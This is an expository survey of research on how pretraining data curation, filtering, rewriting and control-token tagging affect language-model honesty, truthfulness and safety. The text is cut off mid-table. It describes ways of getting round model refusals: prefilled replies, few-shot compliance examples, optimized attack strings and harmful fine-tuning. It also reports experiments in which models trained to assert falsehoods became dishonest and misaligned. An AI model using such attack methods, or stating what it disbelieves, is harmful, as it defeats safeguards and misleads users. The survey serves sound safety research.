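Even if a curator could remove every false sentence, the base model would still hallucinate, meaning it would generate plausible falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for arbitrary facts, which no rule could predict, such as somebody's birthday or what they had for lunch last Tuesday.

1. Suppose that 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training data concern birthdays that appear only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20 percent of further statements from the same source would then give birthdays that do not appear in the data at all.
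2. A good predictor has to allow for this, so about a fifth of the birthday statements it generates should also be new.
3. The model has no way of knowing which new statements are true. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so nearly all its new statements will be false.

In its simplest form, and under an assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, the result holds with at least 99 percent probability for a model trained on n documents:

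hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Miscalibration here measures how far the probabilities a model assigns to statements differ from how often such statements occur in real text. It doesn't measure how confident the model's answers sound to a user, so a model can be well calibrated in this sense and still produce an invented birthday worded as if it were certain.

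The third term is tiny when there are vastly more possible falsehoods than truths, but for birthdays it is 300/364, or about 0.8, which makes the bound nearly useless. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger version in which the corresponding term is only 2/364, and which also covers models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". The paper also explains why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. If a model's probabilities for its likelier statements were too high or too low overall, rescaling them would reduce the loss, and training would find that improvement.

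Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show under similar assumptions that once a model produces statements outside its training data, a larger corpus cannot by itself eliminate hallucination. Copying every document would remove the single mentions, but it would not help either, because those mentions are only used to estimate how much the model has not seen.

The bound does not apply to facts that the data repeat often or to those that follow a rule, as in arithmetic. It also covers invented claims, not repeated myths. In the framework Das and Srivastava use, a "fact" is anything that the source of the training text might contain, so a model that repeated the knuckle myth from its corpus would not count as hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data are true, and expect more errors when they are not.

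Kalai and colleagues also stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A developer could build a system that answers a fixed list of questions correctly and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This system would not hallucinate, though it would not be calibrated in their sense. This favours post-training for at least one part of honesty, admitting ignorance, provided that post-training does not reward guessing.

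Kalai and Vempala suggest that if the training data were entirely true, any falsehood the model produced could be called a lie, because it would be inconsistent with the data. This definition is broader than MASK's, which does not cover guesses made without a belief.

### Believing a falsehood and only stating it

A model trained on false text might come to believe it or only learn to state it. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found that this difference affects how a model behaves on other subjects. They used supervised fine-tuning on finished models, mainly Qwen3.6-27B, training a small set of added parameters.

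Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had models write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, then rewrite them to be increasingly wrong. For one problem whose answer was 108, a mildly wrong solution gave 110 and a very wrong one gave 240. After fine-tuning on mildly wrong mathematics, the model gave misaligned answers to about 4 percent of unrelated open-ended questions, compared with over 60 percent after fine-tuning on the most wrong mathematics. The model also wrote wrong answers to new problems, but when it had to choose between options, it still gave the correct answer a higher probability. The researchers think this conflict between what the model states and what it believes causes the misalignment.

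Very wrong answers are also absurd, so the absurdity itself could be responsible. A second experiment addresses much of this objection by keeping the false fact the same. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 recent events that the model already knew about and, for each event, wrote two sets of questions and answers with the same false outcome. They produced one set by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the falsehood was true and had consequences. They removed these instructions before training.

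The coherent story led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. In the models trained to assert the falsehood, misalignment correlated closely with how strongly their internal states still favoured the truth (0.96, excluding one outlier). Twelve facts can't establish the cause, and the test questions measured misalignment in general. However, internal signals associated with dishonesty and overconfidence were among those that rose most in the first experiment, which fits the explanation.

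Training on a coherent false story thus seems to make a model more honest but less truthful, which is close to the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues warned about. A model has no beliefs at the start of pretraining, so it may come to believe a consistent falsehood it sees then, whereas the same falsehood in fine-tuning may teach it to state what it disbelieves. This difference between stages is only an inference, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test pretraining, midtraining or synthetic documents.

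Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, came closer to pretraining by continuing to train eight models, some already tuned to follow instructions, on documents. Some documents gave false capitals, such as Berlin for France, with 1,000 statements for each country. Matched control models were trained on the same number of true statements.

When Tian and Rizoiu compared the true and false capitals as endings to a simple sentence, the models preferred the false one 96 to 100 percent of the time. In a game using the same facts, the model answered seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed program used the answers to pick one of eight cities. Training on false statements raised the rate of picking the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The program can correct a single wrong answer, which explains only some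 of the gap. In the smallest model, the answers to individual questions also favoured the false capital less than half the time.

It is hard to say what such a model believes. It completes the sentence with Berlin, but most of its other answers do not treat Berlin as the capital. MASK would test beliefs about a capital only with direct questions, so it might record Berlin as the model's belief and count the statement as honest. A curator who checks the effect of false documents only with direct questions could greatly overestimate how much the model believes them.

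Direct questions can also overstate how well a model has recovered from false training data. In one set of runs, Tian and Rizoiu replaced the true statements with false ones and later retrained the model on the truth. It then preferred the right capital in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons but won only 10.8 percent of its games, slightly worse than chance. A control model that had never seen the false statements won 88.4 percent after the same retraining. The retrained model rarely picked the false capital, so the false statements seem to have damaged its ability to use the facts rather than left it with a lasting false belief. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they more often do on the web.

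Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people over a range of matters and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. After this training, 15 of the model's 36 answers contained the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Seven of the 15 gave the figure 183, so a search for that figure would have missed the other eight.

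To find out which part of the posts was responsible, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but described "arrests for arson" still led to claims of arrests in 58 percent of answers. Passages that gave the wrong number but kept the police's wording about charges led to no such claims. A filter that checked only the figures would therefore have kept the passages that led to claims of arrests and removed the ones that didn't.

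## Removing or rewriting bad text, and the side effects

Removing unwanted documents is the simplest way to curate a corpus. Nearly all the evidence about it comes from filtering out toxic text (insults, slurs and threats), harmful requests and dangerous scientific knowledge. No published experiment seems to have filtered a pretraining corpus for lying. The existing experiments are still relevant to honesty because they show how a model behaves when its training data contains few examples of the conduct its developers want it to avoid.

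### What early toxicity filters cost

Nobody can read a whole corpus, so developers usually use a classifier to decide which text is toxic, and its mistakes affect the model. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found that detoxification made models less useful when prompts were in African-American English or mentioned minorities. They blame the toxicity datasets. If many abusive comments in a dataset mention a minority, for instance, a classifier may learn to treat the mention itself as abuse. Some of the techniques they criticized change a model's output rather than its corpus, but a corpus filter trained on the same data would probably make the same mistake.

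*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study of detoxification by Welbl and colleagues for two side effects of filtering, lower-quality data and cultural bias in what the filter removes.

Filtering can also make a model worse at recognizing the kind of text it removes. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained models on the Pile, a large public collection of text, after removing the documents that a classifier rated most toxic. Removing about 9 percent of the data lowered their measures of toxic output by 18 percent on average, and lowered the model's ability to identify toxic text by only 1 percent. Toxicity filtering also hurt performance in most areas of question answering. Across their quality and toxicity filters, they found a trade-off between benchmark performance and the risk of toxic output.

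### Why some bad text can help

These studies mostly tested models straight after pretraining. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if developers also try to detoxify the model afterwards. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, and varied how much text from the forum 4chan they added, so that it made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the data. They trained each version twice, then applied several detoxification methods.

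One of these methods was steering, in which experimenters find a direction in the network's internal state that separates toxic from non-toxic text, and push the state away from the toxic side while the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores on one of their two tests, where 100 is the most toxic.

| Method applied after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
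| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10 percent of the training data and rose again above that share. Li, Chen and colleagues expect the best share to differ between models.

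How much the bad text helps depends a lot on the method. With supervised fine-tuning, the gain was under two points. Strong steering almost eliminated toxicity but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text (its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23). The results for weak steering and preference training are more useful because those methods reduced general ability only slightly.

The explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. A model has to represent far more features of text than its internal state has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

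E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here v(i) is a vector of length 1 that points in the feature's direction. An entanglement of 0 means that a developer can change the feature without touching any other, and a value near 1 means that changing it will also change something unrelated. With N features in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, some overlap is unavoidable:

largest entanglement ≥ √((N − M) ÷ ((N − 1) × M))

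In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, the lower limit on entanglement is 0.43. Li, Chen and colleagues made some features rare in the network's training data, then gradually added more examples of them. The rare features were highly entangled at first, but their entanglement fell sharply as the examples increased. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has seen little of it stores it mixed up with other things, and any attempt to suppress it damages those things too.

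The evidence from the larger models fits this but is modest. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states were about one percentage point more accurate at identifying toxic text when the training data was 25 percent 4chan text than when it was clean. Li, Chen and colleagues emphasize the few parts of the network that improved most, because steering uses those parts.

They list dishonest text among the kinds that developers usually exclude, but they tested only toxicity. Their findings might extend to honesty, since researchers first developed this kind of steering to make models answer more truthfully. A model that had read many lies might represent lying more clearly, and so be easier to steer away from it. But a lie can read exactly like a sincere mistake, so adding lies to the corpus would make that representation clearer only if the surrounding text helped the model identify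 them as lies.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

A developer who wants a model to know about bad conduct without imitating it can rewrite the bad text. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Safety Pretraining*, scoring web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and handling each one according to its score.

- They kept documents with a score of 0.
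- They had a language model rewrite documents with scores of 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the harm. One page, which displayed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were.
- They turned documents with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. They then rewrote these dialogues as educational articles about the ethics involved, which they call moral education.

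They also inserted a special token, the harm tag, at random places in harmful passages, so that it made up about 5 percent of each passage.

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with. Right after pretraining, the rate was 44 percent for an ordinary base model and 11 percent for one with the full treatment. After post-training that included examples of refusal, the rate was close to zero for every model, so the pretraining data no longer seemed to make a difference.

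The difference returned after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the attack success rate after this fine-tuning. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above it.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Safe text only (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
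| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus harm tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse than leaving the corpus untouched. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text cannot learn how to respond to it. The gap is only five points, though, and could be partly due to the particular training run. That is less likely to explain the much larger improvement from the additions. Because Maini and colleagues added them in a fixed order, the figures don't show how much each would achieve alone. Tice and colleagues, who studied text about AI, also conclude that adding suitable documents does not obviously require filtering the rest.

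Introducing the harm tags only during fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining, left the rate at about 30 percent. This is some of the better evidence that the same signal lasts longer if training introduces it early. But the version with early tags also included rewritten text, refusals and moral education, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

The tags are most useful with SafeBeam, a method that uses the model's own predictions to avoid harmful replies. It modifies beam search, which develops several possible replies in parallel and keeps the most probable ones.

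1. The program extends each unfinished reply with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended reply, it reads off the probability that the model would produce the harm tag next.
3. It discards the half of the replies for which this probability is highest.
4. From the rest, it keeps the replies that the model considers most probable overall, and repeats the process for the next token.

The model only needs to have learned which passages tend to contain the tag, and doesn't have to judge explicitly whether a reply is harmful. A similar method for honesty would need a tag that reliably appeared in dishonest passages. It would also detect only what the model associates with those passages, which might be a salesman's tone as much as the falsehood.

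### When to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, then varied the timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained four 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. One received the rewritten text, refusals and tags from the start. The other three began with safe text only. Of these, one received the additions after 20 percent of training, one after 60 percent, and one never. Under ordinary sampling, where the program picks each token at random from the model's ten most likely choices, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four.

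The best starting point depended on the test and on how the model generated its replies.

| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimized attack strings | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The attack strings in the last row are meaningless-looking text that a program adjusts until a particular model starts to comply.

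Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language and facts first, because very early safety training could teach it crude rules. SafeBeam, by contrast, depends on a strong link between the tag and harmful text, which a model can build throughout training. The researchers did not test either explanation. Models that started on the added material later also saw less of it, but safety did not simply rise with the amount, so timing probably has some effect of its own.

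None of the four models was trained on the raw corpus, so the experiment shows that safe text plus explanations is better than safe text alone, but not whether safe text alone is worse than no filtering.

### How the models did under stronger attacks

O'Brien and colleagues tested two post-trained models from Maini and colleagues, one pretrained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. When the prompt included examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the filtered model was considerably more likely to comply too. It was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful replies. This is further evidence that filtering can make a model easier to mislead, although O'Brien and colleagues warn that models this small may not be representative.

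The rewritten text and tags did not protect the model well against strong attacks either. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Maini and colleagues' released model on harmful requests and replies. Attacks then succeeded more than 75 percent of the time, and still more than 60 percent of the time with SafeBeam. Good results after fine-tuning on mathematics are weak evidence that a model will withstand deliberate fine-tuning on harmful material.

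Li, Tang and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to the position of the tags. A tag placed at random can come before the harmful sentence it is supposed to mark, so the model doesn't learn to judge what it has just read. They instead added a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after every hundred words or so, and trained the model to stop after an unsafe one. After fine-tuning on harmful material, this model complied 79.5 percent of the time. The rate was 7 percent when the developer controlled the fine-tuning, mixed in a few of the original safety examples and prompted the model to begin with a verdict.

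Li, Tang and colleagues' most interesting result for filtering comes from a corpus about an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They counted sentences such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as harmless, because a patient might ask about side effects, and sentences such as "heart failure can be caused by drug B" as harmful, because they answer someone who wants to cause heart failure. They trained small models on different versions of the corpus, taught them to refuse harmful questions, and then tried to bypass the refusals.

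With every harmful sentence removed, the model still gave harmful answers to 30.6 percent of questions when attackers wrote the first word of its reply, and to 43.2 percent after benign fine-tuning, because it had inferred the harmful direction from the harmless one. Rewriting the harmful sentences as warnings led to higher rates, 43 and 62 percent. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent.

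### Why a body of knowledge is easier to remove

O'Brien and colleagues had much better results with filtering when they targeted knowledge. They wanted models with little knowledge of the biology relevant to weapons. Their filter first searched each document for listed terms, such as the names of techniques. Over 90 percent of documents contained too few of these terms to need another look. In one version, a classifier selected which of the remaining midtraining documents to remove, and a stricter version removed all of them. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

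The experimenters then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. On multiple-choice questions about the biology the filter targeted, the unfiltered model scored about 44 percent and a filtered one about 34 percent, where chance is 25 percent. When they instead compared the probability each model assigned to each answer on its own, the filtered models scored close to chance. Filtering hardly changed scores on general tests.

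The ignorance also lasted. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing material for 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens, and the models still resisted learning it better than those with protections added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid those later protections but did not bring back the filtered knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Rathi and Radford, supports this and reports that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents. The advantage grows as models get larger.

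This durability does not extend to facts supplied in the prompt. When the experimenters included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it nearly as well as unfiltered models. Filtering had kept them from learning certain facts, but it didn't stop them from repeating those facts when given them.

O'Brien and colleagues explain the contrast with toxicity by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. Knowledge of a laboratory method is precise and comes from a few documents. A model that has never read them can't guess the method, and an attacker who wants to restore that knowledge has to supply the information. Suitable material is expensive to collect, and the developers of the biology test and its documents put their costs at over $200,000.

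A tendency to comply with harmful requests requires no such information, because the model already knows how to answer questions. A few examples in a prompt can be enough to get it to comply. This is O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis, and its main direct support is their test on Maini and colleagues' models. The comparison also involves different model sizes, filters and attacks, so the distinction may be less sharp than it looks.

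In the artificial drug world, the harmful sentences that were removed also contained knowledge, but the model could derive it from the remaining text. This suggests that filtering works best when the model cannot reconstruct the removed content from the rest of the corpus.

### What carries over to honesty

Lying is a poor target for filtering. To lie about knuckle cracking, a model must believe that it is harmless, know how to write that it causes arthritis, and have some reason to do so. The model can learn the first two even from a perfectly honest corpus, which contains facts, negations, novels, and medical articles that describe the arthritis myth to correct it. To make lying difficult, a developer would have to remove so much ordinary text that the model would be nearly useless.

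Filtering could still make lying less frequent without making it impossible. Base models match the frequencies in their training text, and Longpre and colleagues' toxicity filter reduced toxic output. If fewer sources in the corpus lied, a model might be less inclined to lie when the prompt favored neither lying nor honesty. The toxicity experiments give no strong reason to be confident that this effect would survive post-training.

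Filtering might do more for truthfulness than for honesty. A myth, like a laboratory method, is a piece of information, and a model that was never trained on it is unlikely to repeat it. But that model also could not correct the myth, and might pick it up from a web page in its prompt.

Removing deceptive text would probably leave a model with a poorer understanding of deception. A model that had read no frauds, hoaxes or false alibis might be bad at answering questions about them, noticing that an email is a scam, or checking another model's work. It is less clear how much this would make its own statements less honest. A model has to recognize harm to refuse a harmful request, which is presumably why the models trained only on safe text did badly, but it can answer a neutral question honestly just by saying what it believes. However, many of MASK's pressure prompts are requests for deception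 that aren't labeled as such, and a model that doesn't recognize the deception may carry them out.

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) takes this argument further by proposing to fine-tune models on true statements mixed with 5 to 10 percent falsehoods, each labelled as false. Its premise is that a model cannot learn truthfulness without being shown what makes a claim false. Tian and Rizoiu's work offers some support. They taught a model false capitals, then trained it further on text that did not mention those countries. The number of prompts it answered with a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the correct capitals suppressed the false answers. A developer who has already trained a model on a myth therefore can't expect clean text on other subjects to remove it. The result doesn't show that a model must see falsehoods to learn truthfulness.

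Rathi and Radford found that their filtering did not harm alignment and could reinforce later training to refuse, which is a reason not to overstate the drawbacks of keeping a model ignorant. However, their filter removed a specialized subject, and deception comes up in almost every subject.

Rewriting seems more promising than deletion for instilling honesty. A developer could turn a hoax into an account of the hoax, which would keep the information about how people deceive but remove the example of someone doing it. Some of Maini and colleagues' refusal dialogues concern fraud, deception and disinformation. They teach a model not to help other people deceive, which is related to being honest but not the same. The results of rewriting also depend on the model that does it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers to include false information, hoping to strengthen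 their filter, and found that this often raised scores on the biology test. They suspect that familiarity with the vocabulary helped on the test, and that falsehoods written one document at a time did not give the trained model a coherent false belief.

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, recommends filtering to reduce a model's exposure to deceptive patterns but notes that it is often prohibitively expensive at scale. O'Brien and colleagues kept the cost low because a word list could clear most documents without further review. Lies don't have distinctive words, so filtering them out would probably require running a more capable model on far more of the corpus.

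Filtering also carries a political risk. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of alignment techniques, points out that word lists can remove particular historical events from a corpus and that classifiers can remove viewpoints. If the filtered corpus is public, other developers may train on it without knowing what is missing. A filter for falsehoods is especially open to this abuse because its operator has to decide which disputed claims are false.

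*The Secret Agenda* (2025), a study of strategic lying by language models, comes closest to proposing an experiment on lying. It suggests, as a topic for research, that models may have learned deceptive language from documents from a notorious corporate fraud, which make up about 0.16 percent of the Pile. The paper did not test this. A test would train models with and without these documents, give them the same post-training, and compare them on a measure such as MASK. The effect might be hard to detect with so small a share of the corpus, and most of what people write inside a dishonest company is probably honest.

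## Tagging text with feedback instead of removing it

Conditional training keeps the text that a filter would remove and relies on control tokens to stop the model from imitating it.

### How the tags work

Korbak and colleagues used this procedure:

1. A scoring program reads each segment of a document (a sentence or a line of code) and gives it a score, R, where higher is better.
2. The developer chooses a threshold, t.
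3. A program puts a "good" control token in front of every segment that scores at least t, and a "bad" token in front of every other segment.
4. The model trains on the tagged text in the usual way. It has to predict the control tokens too, so it also learns to anticipate whether the next segment will be good or bad.
5. To generate text, the operators start the model with the good token and set the probability of the bad token to zero.

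In experiments, tagging each segment worked much better than tagging whole documents, which is what earlier researchers had done. This makes sense for a web page that is mostly fine but contains one insult.

The table compares the objectives that three training methods maximize for a document x with segments x₁ to xₙ, where π is the probability the model gives to a piece of text.

| Method | Objective for one document |
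|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | log π(x) |
| Filtering | log π(x) if the average of R(x₁), …, R(xₙ) is above t; otherwise 0 |
| Conditional training | log π(c₁, x₁, …, cₙ, xₙ), where cᵢ is the good token if R(xᵢ) ≥ t and the bad token otherwise |

Conditional training is therefore just ordinary pretraining on a slightly longer document.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 answers to a question and 700 of them are true. A scorer judges 90 percent of the true answers and 90 percent of the false ones correctly. It gives the good token to 630 true answers and 30 false ones, and the bad token to 70 true answers and 270 false ones. If a model exactly matches the frequencies in its training text, it will answer as follows:

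| Training | True answers | Text discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | None |
| Filtering | 95% | 34% |
| Conditional, after the good token | 95% | None |
| Conditional, after the bad token | 21% | None |

Filtering and tagging give equally accurate answers because both rely on the same scorer. However, the tagged model is also trained on the 340 answers that filtering removes, 70 of which are true.

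Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, a doctoral thesis, describes the good token as evidence in a Bayesian calculation:

P(text | good) ∝ P(text) × P(good | text)

In the example, a true answer is nine times as likely as a false one to get the good token, so the token multiplies the odds of a true answer by nine, from 7:3 to 21:1. With the same scorer, the final odds are lower where falsehoods are more common. If 70 of every 100 forum posts repeat the knuckle myth, the odds of a true answer rise from 3:7 to 27:7, a probability of about 79 percent. Filtering would reach the same figure but discard 66 percent of the posts.

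These figures all measure truthfulness. After the good token, a model writes the kind of text that the scorer rates highly. If the scorer always rates a particular myth as true, the model will repeat the myth after the good token, even if it has learned from the rest of the corpus that the myth is false. The training would have caused the model to lie. A developer could instead tag text as sincere or insincere. The model would then imitate sincere writers, which seems closer to honesty, but it would still be stating what those writers believe, which may not be what it believes.

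Tagging does have one advantage over reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues point out that conditional training teaches a model to imitate text that scored above a threshold, without rewarding it for scoring any higher. They compare this to quantilization, a proposal that an AI should choose from the top few percent of its options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, which may score well only because of a flaw in the scoring. A model trained on tagged text can still copy falsehoods that the scorer mistakenly rated highly, but training doesn't reward it for inventing more convincing ones.

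### The first experiments

Korbak and colleagues trained small models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens each. None of their three tasks measured honesty or truthfulness:

- **Toxicity:** the score came from a classifier that estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic.
- **Personal data:** a program counted items such as names, email addresses and phone numbers.
- **Code style:** a program counted violations of the standard style guide for the programming language Python.

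After training, each model wrote 4,096 short texts with no prompt, except that models trained with tags were given the good token. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the conditional one, about thirteen times lower. The conditional model's score was still falling when training ended.

The experimenters scored these texts with the same program that had tagged the training data, which probably makes the method look better than it is. In the example above, the 5 percent of answers after the good token that are false are copies of answers the scorer had wrongly approved. If the developer checked the model with that scorer, it would approve nearly every answer. This would be a bigger problem for honesty than it is for toxicity, because a reader can spot many of a toxicity classifier's mistakes, while an honesty classifier's mistakes would include the most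 convincing falsehoods.

Korbak and colleagues also simulated an attacker. They had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, write prompts that might bring out bad text, then showed it the prompts that had worked best and asked for more. After ten rounds, the conditional models' scores for toxicity and personal data were still up to ten times better than the ordinary models'. But the scores got worse with each round, without levelling off.

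The results were more mixed for the individual prompts that produced the worst text. On toxicity, the highest average score for any prompt was 0.96 for the ordinary model and 0.16 for the conditional one. On personal data, the conditional model did worse, at 0.058 against 0.036. Its worst prompt was a list of made-up email addresses. The good token came before this list, but the list was presumably stronger evidence of what kind of text would come next. An honesty token might fail in the same way if a user's prompt strongly suggested that a lie should follow.

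The tags had little effect on the models' language abilities. Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-data models on eight language-understanding tasks. The conditional models averaged 71.4 and 72.5 points, compared with 72.1 for both ordinary models, and those differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The conditional model was worse than the ordinary one at writing working programs, where filtering came closest to matching the ordinary model.

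Filtering was generally a strong alternative, beating conditional training on code style and coming second on toxicity. Its main drawback was that, for personal data and code, the filtered models' predictions moved further from GPT-3's, which the researchers treated as a rough sign of lost ability. That measure favours models trained the same way as GPT-3, so the drawback may be smaller than it appears. The two methods also used different cutoffs. For toxicity, only about the least toxic 5 percent of sentences got the good token, while filtering kept about the least toxic quarter of documents, and the model trained on them roughly four times.

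Three other methods did less well overall. Unlikelihood training, which penalizes a model for giving high probability to the words of a bad segment, resisted toxic prompts best but was the least robust for personal data. The other two, which gave more weight to higher-scoring segments, barely improved behaviour and made the models noticeably less capable.

### Was it the timing or the amount?

These experiments are best known for comparing pretraining with fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues trained models in the ordinary way for the first 50 or 90 percent of training and used feedback only for the rest. The table gives their results for personal data, where lower scores are better.

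| When the model received feedback | Tokens with feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Last 50% of training | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Last 10% of training | About 330 million | 0.0023 |

(The paper's text gives the last amount as 3.3 billion tokens in one place, but that is the length of the whole training run.) The model trained with feedback throughout also resisted attacks better. It took ten rounds of attacks on personal data to bring its score to the level a fine-tuned model reached after one.

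Korbak and colleagues take these results as support for their view that preventing bad habits works better than removing them. In their companion post, they call this the Fresh Start Hypothesis and say they do not have strong evidence for it. They note that the studies they cite on how rarely models forget may not apply when the new training rewards forgetting.

The comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the models that started receiving feedback late also received much less of it. The model with feedback throughout had ten times as much as the one with feedback only at the end. Since the conditional models kept improving as they read more tagged text, less feedback should lead to worse scores even if timing made no difference. Korbak and colleagues also conclude that good behaviour depends closely on the amount of feedback, which is a different claim from the Fresh Start Hypothesis.

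The models that started late were also at a disadvantage because they had never seen the control tokens. Adding the tokens made the models noticeably worse for about the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, nearly a third of the shorter run.

The amount of feedback may not explain everything, though. Halving it raised the score by 0.0005, and cutting the remainder by 80 percent raised it by only 0.0005 more. If only the amount mattered, the second cut should probably have done more damage than the first. Switching methods partway through training may itself do harm, either because the model has habits to unlearn or because the tokens are new. Three results are too few to tell these explanations apart.

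A fairer test would give two models the same number of tagged tokens, one early in training and the other late. An appendix to the paper plots a similar comparison, in which half a run of conditional training comes either before or after half a run of ordinary training, but the text does not discuss the result. Even a test like this would not isolate the effect of timing, because the model that sees tags early finishes on untagged text, which teaches it to imitate the raw corpus again.

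Sam and colleagues varied when models began training on rewritten text, refusals and harm tags. They then trained simple classifiers to tell safe text from harmful text using the models' internal states. Starting earlier made the two kinds of text easier to separate, though the effect was slight without tags and much clearer with them. Yet under ordinary sampling, the models that started later usually behaved more safely. Being able to distinguish safe text from harmful text evidently doesn't make a model produce safe text unless the generation method uses that distinction, as SafeBeam does by avoiding replies likely to lead to a harm tag. The same could easily be true of lies, so a model that recognizes them might still produce them.

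Korbak and colleagues' comparison also provides little evidence about modern post-training. They compared conditional pretraining only with supervised fine-tuning, leaving out their attempts at reinforcement learning because the results were worse. In the companion post, they expect reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to need fewer examples to produce a usable assistant, and suggest that conditional pretraining could reduce how much RLHF a developer needs.

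### What came after

Google used control tokens to reduce toxicity in PaLM 2, a large language model it released in 2023. Korbak and colleagues mention that this worked well even though only a fraction of the pretraining data carried the tokens. That would save considerable work, because a developer would not have to score the whole corpus. However, *Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open training corpus, notes that Google's report gives too little detail about the method. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the tokens contributed.

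LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, proposed a broader set of labels. Its *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* describes a language model that reads about 2,000 words of a document and produces tags for it. In its example, the model received only the body text of a news article. That may be enough to identify the article's subject or tone, but often not whether it is true.

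No developer of a leading model seems to have described tagging a whole corpus for good and bad conduct since then. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists only filtering harmful content from the pretraining data and safety-focused post-training as safety work. Companies do not publish everything they do, so this is weak evidence that they have rejected tagging.

Researchers have had more success with a tag that is easier to obtain, a document's web address. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the source website's name before each document for the first 90 percent of training, then removed it for the last 10 percent. The model did not have to predict the address. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on average across ten tests as an ordinary model trained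 on 240 billion.

The researchers could also use the addresses to steer the model. Starting a text with Wikipedia's address made toxic output several times less likely. On a test of common sense, the model answered 60.9 percent of questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia website, and 53.6 percent when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model had learned from the documents what kind of text to associate with each source, without anyone scoring the sites.

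Gao and colleagues ran one of the few tagging experiments with any measure of truthfulness, since their ten tests included TruthfulQA. The table shows the models' scores without a web address in the prompt.

| Parameters | Ordinary pretraining | Pretraining with addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 39.2 | 37.9 |
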